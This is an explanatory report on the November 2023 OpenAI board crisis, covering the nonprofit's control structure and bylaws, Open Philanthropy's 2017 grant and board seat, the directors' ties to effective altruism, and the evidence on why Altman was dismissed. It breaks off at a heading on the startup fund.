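# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as a test of influence through governance

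## OpenAI's structure and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats. Many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI had come to think that they could make an AI company safer by holding seats, votes or veto rights in the bodies that control it, an approach that can be called influence through governance. The crisis tested this approach, because directors with that kind of power used it on the most important decision a board makes, the choice of chief executive, and their decision was reversed in less than a week.

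Some of the people who took this approach belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It began around 2010 among philosophers and charity evaluators in Britain and the United States, and its early causes included malaria nets and others where a donor can estimate the lives saved per dollar. Some members came to believe that reducing the risks from advanced AI might do even more good, because the harm could reach everyone and few others were funding work to prevent it. The movement's largest funder of AI work obtained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and at least two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had ties to EA.

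### The structure in 2023, from the top down

OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation that its founders registered in Delaware in December 2015, was at the top of OpenAI's structure. It had no shares, so nobody could take it over by buying them. The founders also permanently dedicated its property to charitable purposes and barred directors and other private persons from profiting from its income or assets.

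By 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they could expect in donations. OpenAI (2019) announced a commercial arm to raise the money and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return on stakes in it, up to a ceiling that each investor negotiated in advance. For the first round the ceiling was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

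*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the nonprofit controlled the companies beneath it. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and most investors held their stakes. (In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and share the returns.) OpenAI LP owned most of the operating company, and OpenAI GP LLC was that company's manager. The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled both companies through OpenAI GP LLC, although the nonprofit may not have owned most of the business. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that its share of the partnership was 50 per cent or less.

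Microsoft was at the bottom of this chain, with 49 per cent of the operating company by the time of the crisis. It had pledged $1 billion around 2019, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, and reportedly about $10 billion more in early 2023, partly as computing credits. An investor of that size would normally ask for a board seat and get one, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out. Neither Microsoft nor the venture capital firms that had invested had a seat, and the nonprofit's board did not have to consult any of them.

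The paperwork investors signed began with a large purple box stating that the mission came first. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the operating agreement, under which the company's duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In the same agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point.

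Throughout the crisis, Fortune (2023) and others quoted a line from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. Humanity cannot sue a board, and the lawyers who wrote about the case described the duty in more ordinary terms. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) observed that people at OpenAI understood its directors to have the usual duties of a nonprofit's board. Aprill and colleagues interpret those duties as owed to the nonprofit corporation in light of its charitable purposes. None of these accounts of the duty gives investors a claim to the board's loyalty.

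Under a rule OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported a stricter rule during the crisis, that no director could have a financial interest. That report is probably wrong, since Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, has testified that he held equity when he left the company in 2024.

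OpenAI no longer has this structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organization turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

### Why four votes were enough

OpenAI had to file its bylaws with the California attorney general, who oversees charities there, so anyone can read them. The version attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) took effect in January 2016. The rule that mattered in 2023 concerns "members". A corporation without shares can have members, who vote on certain matters much as shareholders do elsewhere. OpenAI's members were all of its directors and nobody else. As members, they had the exclusive right to elect directors and to remove them, with or without cause. They could also act without a meeting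 and "without prior notice", as soon as enough of them had signed a written consent to make up the votes they would have needed at a full meeting. More than half of the directors could therefore remove any of the others by signing a document, without telling that person beforehand.

The same people faced stricter rules when they acted as a board. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, and the board could act in writing without a meeting only if every director consented. Dismissing a chief executive is an act of the board. A majority that wanted to dismiss a chief executive who was also a director, without warning him, could therefore first remove him and his likely supporters from the board in writing. The remaining directors could then dismiss him by unanimous written consent. The four directors' actions in 2023 fit this pattern,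 since they removed two colleagues from the board and all four signed the termination. The order in which they signed the papers is an inference from the bylaws.

The 2016 bylaws limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the directors must by then have amended the bylaws or stopped following them exactly. The removal rule seems to have survived. In the week after the dismissal, The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* described the 2016 bylaws as still giving a majority the right to add or remove directors. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness in a later lawsuit over OpenAI, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025.

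At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. Reid Hoffman (the investor and co-founder of LinkedIn), Shivon Zilis (a venture capitalist) and Will Hurd (a former Republican congressman) resigned that year. The BBC reported that senior directors who left around that time often cited conflicts of interest. The remaining directors had not filled any of the three seats by November, so the board had six members and four were a majority. That was an unusually small board for a company with a reported value of $80 billion or more.

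Of the six who remained, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman were co-founders who worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board. The other three were outside directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018, as Piedmont Exedra reported from her testimony. Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

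On a board of nine, a majority was five. If Altman and Brockman voted against removal, Sutskever and the three outside directors would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd as well. On a board of six, they had a majority by themselves, but only if all four agreed. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and that it had not been feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

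### From the vote to the settlement

Much of the detail about the next few days became public only through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, another co-founder, left the board in 2018 and later sued. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he alleged that OpenAI's leaders had turned to making money behind his back. Lawyers in the case, *Musk v. Altman*, took depositions from several of the people involved and showed a jury their text messages in spring 2026.

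*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley privately signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around noon Pacific time on Friday, minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within the next half hour, and the public statement followed soon after. In it, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering its work. It also said the board had lost confidence in his ability to lead. The directors gave no example. They praised Murati at some length, predicted a "seamless transition", and said Brockman would step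 down as chairman but stay at the company and report to the new chief executive.

Brockman resigned the same day. By the evening, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) was citing reports that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft had received very little notice. One investor told Fortune that the board had not informed investors at all.

On Saturday 18 November, Altman's supporters, reportedly including Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital, were already pressing for his return. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then let a deadline pass. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the board also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He did not know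 which side had approached the other first. He said the talks were extremely short and ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The main disagreement was over who would sit on a new board. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to accept one configuration, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati, still formally in charge, was by then working to bring Altman back. But the directors issued a statement that the board "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video streaming site Twitch.

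Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over fourteen hours that night. When Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. She described Shear as "rando twitch guy". Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 a.m. on Monday the 20th, while *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary from the time, has Shear taking over from Murati on the 19th. Time zones may fully explain the discrepancy.

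On Monday 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, with Pachocki and others from OpenAI. He also offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. The offer strengthened the threat in a letter that OpenAI's staff sent to the board that day, which said they might leave for the new Microsoft group unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The signatories, with Murati listed first, complained about how the board had dismissed Altman and about its decision to replace Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company".

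Counts of the signatures differ. Field, writing in May 2026 with access to the trial exhibits, gives more than 750. A tally for 20 November 2023 has 745 of 770 employees, about 97 per cent. Some early reports have lower numbers, presumably because people were adding their names through the day.

Sutskever also signed the petition. He publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions and now wanted Altman back. Early that Monday, Murati wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that "Ilya signed our petition", which was her reason for thinking that the board was close to resigning. On paper, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him, because the board had four members with Altman and Brockman gone.

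Altman's move to Microsoft looked likely for another day or so. An article by Aspan (2023), published around midday on Tuesday 21 November, includes a photograph of Altman with "his new employer", Nadella. That night the two sides reached an agreement that ended the crisis, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again, replacing Shear, who had held the post for two days.

The settlement established a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Altman also accepted an inquiry into the events, for which the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The three directors were to appoint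 more members later but did not specify how many. Microsoft, which had no representation on the board on 17 November, was to have a non-voting observer.

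## Board seats as a way to influence an AI company

Each of OpenAI's directors had a vote on who ran the company, unlike employees who worried about safety, foundations that paid for safety research at universities, or campaigners who asked Congress for new rules. Influence through governance differs from these approaches because it relies on a formal right to take part in the company's decisions.

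Funding safety research pays for knowledge that companies can use or ignore. Working inside a lab brings a person closer to the decisions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who joined Anthropic in 2025, makes the case for this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, arguing that only a company at the frontier can do some kinds of useful work, such as developing safety measures cheap enough that its competitors copy them. But employees work under a chief executive, who can overrule or fire them. Lobbying for laws has the widest reach, since a law would also bind companies whose leaders do not care about the risks. In the same interview, Karnofsky says he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy.

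Passing a law takes a majority of a legislature, while a majority of OpenAI's board in November 2023 was four people. Board seats are appealing because they let a few people use a power that already exists, but that power affects only one company and lasts only as long as they hold the seats.

### The 2017 grant

Karnofsky had tried this approach at OpenAI. In 2017 he was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a San Francisco foundation that gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation publicly explained its decision to recommend $30 million for OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million, to spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The foundation received no equity.

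OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing a partnership. It thought general support would probably do some good, but said that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". So the foundation could have simply funded research at OpenAI, but it preferred a role in how OpenAI was run.

The foundation's plans for that role were modest. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week to attend staff and other meetings. He planned to encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. The foundation planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. The reviewers would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's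 activities or to the foundation's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups, and how far its leaders and the foundation agreed about the risks.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered to the decision because the foundation relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, for the judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its criteria. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. Christiano ran alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit in 2026, according to the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

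### What has to be true for a board seat to help

The reasoning behind such a seat can be set out as five premises:

1. A leading AI company will have a large effect on how well the arrival of advanced AI goes.
2. A director learns what the company is doing and gets a hearing from its leaders.
3. What the director says changes what the company does.
4. If the director and the company's leaders come into serious conflict, the power attached to the seat prevails.
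5. The gains are larger than the harm done by helping the company, for instance by speeding up its work or improving its reputation.

Open Philanthropy's fullest argument was that OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected leading companies to shape the field in which safety researchers would make their careers and to give their work legitimacy. This part of the argument has held up well, although few people in March 2017 would have expected a nonprofit research lab with no product to become the centre of the AI industry.

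The foundation also gave reasons to expect that OpenAI would share information and listen to it. Both organisations were in San Francisco, their staff already knew one another, and OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us". The foundation said less about whether OpenAI would change any decisions after listening. It hoped for "productive discussion" and sensibly planned to assess the actual effect in its reviews.

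The foundation expected disagreements with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while the foundation thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but it wrote that it would not be surprised by new ones. It did not discuss how a serious disagreement would end. The 2017 text has nothing about overruling a chief executive, or about whether staff and funders would accept it if the board tried.

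That omission is easier to criticise now than it was then. Altman became chief executive only in 2019, the same year OpenAI set up its commercial arm and took its first money from Microsoft. In 2017 there were no investors to resist the board and no employees with stakes in a profitable company. Karnofsky would also have had only one vote on a board of up to seven, so he could not have overruled anyone alone, and his plans required only persuasion.

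Still, persuasion and power are hard to separate on a board. Executives have an extra reason to listen to a director who could, with a few colleagues, remove them. If they believe an attempt to remove them would fail, they no longer have that reason, and the director has only the influence of a well-informed adviser. The premise about conflict therefore matters even in years without conflict.

The foundation said least about the harm its grant might do, and did not consider that the money might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner. It described the grant as the kind of bet it was willing to make, spending a lot of money on "a relatively small chance of very large impact". That reasoning makes sense for a rich foundation if the most it can lose is $30 million, and one failure does not show that the bet was foolish. It is a weaker defence if the grant could also have made things worse.

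### What the seat achieved before 2023

OpenAI's bylaws let the directors elect and remove one another, so Karnofsky could stay on the board only as long as a majority of them wanted him there. Open Philanthropy did not own his seat, although people often describe it as having bought one. The foundation had no shares to vote and, once its three-year grant ended, no further payments to withhold unless it renewed the grant.

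Very little is public about what Karnofsky did as a director. He was still on the board in March 2019, so he was there when the nonprofit decided to keep legal control over its new commercial arm, but it is not known whether he shaped that decision. The most direct account comes from Moskovitz, who defended the grant in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure what he could legally share, and he added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. That is fair, but outsiders still cannot trace any specific decision to Karnofsky's seat.

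Karnofsky left the board in 2021, reportedly citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Toner joined the same year. In *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, a discussion on the same forum, readers noticed the change from the list of directors on OpenAI's website. One was surprised, since Karnofsky's seat had been a major condition of the grant, but pointed out that the grant had covered only three years. Another guessed that Karnofsky had agreed to Toner replacing him, because she used to work at Open Philanthropy and he probably knew her well.

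If Karnofsky recommended Toner, the 2017 grant indirectly helped put her on the board, where she voted for the dismissal. But this is only a guess, and the other directors still had to elect her. The terms published in 2017 gave the foundation no right to name Karnofsky's successor.

Later testimony cast doubt on the premise that directors are well informed. Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched a video deposition in which Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. The launch, in November 2022, was the most consequential product decision OpenAI had made. Karnofsky's planned weekly visits might have kept him better informed. Toner, by contrast, lived in Washington for at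 least part of her time on the board, Sutskever believed, and did not attend every meeting in person. Directors have the right to ask questions, but they rely on people at the company to tell them about plans such as a launch.

### Whether the grant helped OpenAI move faster

Critics raised the possible harm within weeks of the announcement. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), not to be confused with the former director Reid Hoffman, noted that the grant came to only 3 per cent of the $1 billion or so in funding that OpenAI's founders had announced. If OpenAI was not getting a meaningful amount of money, he reasoned, it must be getting something else, most obviously the endorsement of a foundation known for taking AI risk seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He expected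 people who later wanted to support AI safety to take this as a sign that the experts approved of OpenAI.

Hoffman's readers disagreed with him in the comments. One could not think of anyone who took OpenAI more seriously because of the foundation, and wondered why a company with famous founders and plenty of talent would need its approval. Another pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion had been pledged rather than received, so $30 million might be a sizeable share of the cash it could spend. Hoffman replied that this would make matters worse, because the foundation would then be substantially enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the risk from AI. He argued that the grant sped up OpenAI's work if the money mattered to it, and otherwise benefited OpenAI by improving its reputation.

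Moskovitz thought the money mattered little. He reread messages from the time, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019. Alternatively, the other founding donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going at effectively zero. He hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up.

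Moskovitz's critics on the forum doubted that other money would have been just as good. They argued that training new kinds of AI models was unpredictable in 2017, and that more money would buy more attempts before OpenAI had to show investors a success. They also wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise the same sum. Moskovitz answered that young organisations commonly give seats to major funders and that nobody had been negotiating hard. As he remembered it, Altman's attitude was closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

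Moskovitz was in a good position to know this, but he also had a reason to see it that way because the money was his. I would not put much weight on either side's estimate of how the grant affected OpenAI's speed, since nobody can know how fast OpenAI would have moved from 2017 to 2019 without it. After 2019, $10 million a year was trivial compared with Microsoft's funding.

But his defence implies a weakness in the strategy. If OpenAI could easily have done without the money, the money gave the foundation no leverage, and Karnofsky was on the board because OpenAI's leaders liked having him there. A seat held on those terms is useful for giving friendly advice but weak in a dispute with those leaders.

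The grant's reputational effect is harder to dismiss than its financial one. A well-known funder's support probably made it easier for people who worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, and some of them did important work there. The size of the grant does not help to answer the larger question of whether those people made OpenAI safer, sped up its work, or both.

Karnofsky defended the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview from before the dismissal. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called whether OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable". He said the grant was a separate question because much of its purpose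 was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not name a decision that had gone differently as a result.

### How closely the four directors were tied to effective altruism

After the dismissal, many people attributed it to effective altruists, but how many of the four directors fit that label depends on how it is defined. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three with "deep ties" to the movement: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Members of the movement who discussed the news online as it broke counted only Toner and McCauley. Two months before the dismissal, OpenAI had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists" and that their dealings with the movement were largely about AI safety.

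The counts differ partly because they are based on different criteria. The criterion might be whether a director belonged to or had worked for the movement's organisations, shared its beliefs about AI, or had acted together with others in it.

McCauley has the clearest institutional tie to effective altruism. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, and Semafor reported that William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who is probably its best-known member, had named her among a small group of "senior figures". Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and several other organisations linked to the movement. Her employer in 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy. Semafor went too far when it called her a leader of a major EA group on that basis, because the centre studies security policy, but her earlier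 jobs do establish the tie. She and McCauley both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is also linked to the movement. OpenAI's statement that none of its directors were effective altruists is defensible only if the term is limited to people who call themselves effective altruists.

D'Angelo's connection to effective altruism is the hardest to judge. Semafor's evidence was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook in its early years, sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and had repeatedly expressed concerns about AI like those of the movement. The first two are ties to Moskovitz, who funds effective altruism, but one would expect such ties between two early Facebook employees who went on to run technology companies, and they do not make D'Angelo a member of the movement.

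D'Angelo's beliefs also do not settle whether he was an effective altruist. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but so did Sutskever, Murati and Altman. Since Altman signed it too, treating such shared beliefs as a sign of effective altruism does not help explain why the board dismissed him. Other people read D'Angelo's public comments and concluded that he was not especially worried about AI. On this evidence, he had a business connection to the movement's main donor and some overlapping views, so "at least two" is a better count of the effective altruists on the board than three.

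Sutskever had no such institutional tie. Semafor fairly described his views on AI as "generally sympathetic" to the movement's, since in 2023 he was helping to lead OpenAI's research on how to control systems more intelligent than people. But he had come to those concerns as one of the leading researchers in the field, and had spent the previous eight years building the technology at OpenAI. Anyone who attributes Altman's dismissal to effective altruists has to explain why someone outside the movement gave them the vote they needed.

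### Whether they acted as a bloc

The four directors coordinated. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman with the three outside directors and then sent them a 52-page memo they had asked him to prepare. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

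That is coordination among directors about a chief executive, and Sutskever's testimony contains no evidence that Toner and McCauley acted on behalf of the movement or that anyone at Open Philanthropy or Anthropic guided them. Much of the testimony is hard to reconcile with such a plan. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently before the discussions that led to the dismissal. D'Angelo, who probably asked for the memo, had the weakest tie to the movement of the three. In October 2023, a month before Sutskever and Toner both voted to remove Altman, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board.

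During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, traced a chain of relationships from Toner to Anthropic. She asked him whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's connection but confirmed the marriage. Eddy then asked whether Daniela was married to Dario Amodei, corrected herself when Sutskever said no, and established that they were siblings and both at Anthropic. Sutskever's own lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

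Eddy did not say outright what the chain was meant to prove, but the natural reading is that Toner had a reason to favour a competitor. Every link is real, and Open Philanthropy had disclosed the engagement in 2017. But the chain goes from a director to her former employer, then to the man who ran it, then to his wife's company. That is a reason to look for a conflict of interest. Showing that the conflict affected Toner's vote would require evidence of something she or the others did because of it.

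Eddy also asked whether Karnofsky was associated with Anthropic, and Sutskever believed that he had been at some point. In November 2023, Karnofsky still worked at Open Philanthropy, and his tie to Anthropic was through his marriage. Berger (2024) announced his departure the following April in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and Karnofsky did not join Anthropic until 2025.

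OpenAI had strong reason to look for evidence of a plan, and it could question a key participant under oath. Its lawyer found only family relationships and a list of affiliations, which is some evidence against a plan, although unreleased private messages could still show otherwise. The one direct contact with Anthropic that Sutskever described was about the failed merger, and he said it took place on the weekend after the vote.

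## Why the board dismissed Altman

People who followed the crisis have suggested three reasons why the four directors dismissed Altman. The directors may have thought that OpenAI was building something dangerous or moving too fast, they may have stopped believing what Altman told them, or they may have been fighting him for control of the company. More than one of these can be true, and the directors' ties to effective altruism do not explain why they voted as they did. The reason matters because directors who fear a dangerous product are trying to stop it, while those who cannot believe their chief executive are trying to regain the ability to supervise him.

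### Whether the directors feared a dangerous product

The best-known version of this explanation came from Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he attacked the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and blamed misplaced concern about existential risk. Investors had no seats on the board, so he was presumably inferring the directors' motive from their beliefs.

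Toner contradicted him when she formally resigned on 30 November 2023, writing that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Toner, 2023). The next month she told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as quoted in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she also disputed speculation that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors.

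Toner's denial is not enough on its own, because a director who had tried to slow OpenAI and failed would have good reason to deny it. But OpenAI's new leaders, who had no reason to protect her, agree with her. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale, the law firm they hired, concluded that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. OpenAI also had an interest in that conclusion, since it would not want customers to think its board had found a product unsafe. Still, it is hard to see why both sides would hide the same motive.

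The best evidence for Khosla's view is a remark Toner made after the vote. According to Sutskever's testimony, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". OpenAI's staff quoted the remark in their letter to the board. According to The Decoder, Toner later explained that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer.

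She was right in principle, because a charity whose duty is to its mission could let its company fail if the company were doing more harm than good. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, though he definitely did not agree at the time. The directors did not act on the idea either. Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, points out that they agreed to give up control and restore Altman when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner's remark, made under pressure, is weak evidence of why she had voted to dismiss him.

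### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed case against Altman from before the vote is the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three outside directors. On its first page, he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already told the outside directors this in person and thought the appropriate response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

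Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side, so there is much less evidence about why the directors removed Brockman from the board than about why they dismissed Altman.

Much of the memo concerned how Altman managed people. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever described a conflict between Murati and Daniela Amodei from before Amodei left for Anthropic. He also complained that when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever thought he should have rejected them outright. Another section dealt with Pachocki, the director of research. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever considered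 lying. He also accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback.

One section directly concerned safety. It dealt with whether a new model had to go before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever complained that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's view on this, but he did not argue that the model was dangerous.

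Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not speak to several of the other people he named. At least one of his claims was probably wrong. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had reportedly heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Toner later said publicly that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, its co-founder, denied this in a statement reproduced in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 post that checks her claims. Graham said that Y Combinator told Altman it would need another leader if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, and that Altman agreed.

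Other former colleagues described Altman in similar terms. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed with a legal scholar in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. They drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he is hardly neutral. But he and Sutskever had been on opposite sides of a dispute about who should lead OpenAI's research, so it is less likely that they simply shared a grievance. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked under Altman for two years, posted publicly that Altman was always nice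 to him but had lied to him "on various occasions".

### The allegations and Altman's answers

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Altman soon replied that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. In the 2026 trial he also rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). These denials are general, and he has answered some specific allegations more fully than others.

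#### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner's claim that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT is first-hand, and she made it on the podcast and under oath. Altman does not seem to dispute it. He replied that OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available to developers for about eight months, and that he had talked to the board about a plan for gradual releases. Few people at OpenAI expected the product to succeed as it did. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it, and the highest guess was 100,000.

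*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* concludes that the claim is true but does not clearly show misconduct, because nobody has produced a rule or an agreed expectation that Altman broke. That conclusion was reasonable in 2024. In 2026 Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reason to help Musk's case. Her testimony is still evidence that a director outside the group of four also thought the board should have heard about the launch, though it does not show that Altman meant to deceive anyone.

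#### The startup fund

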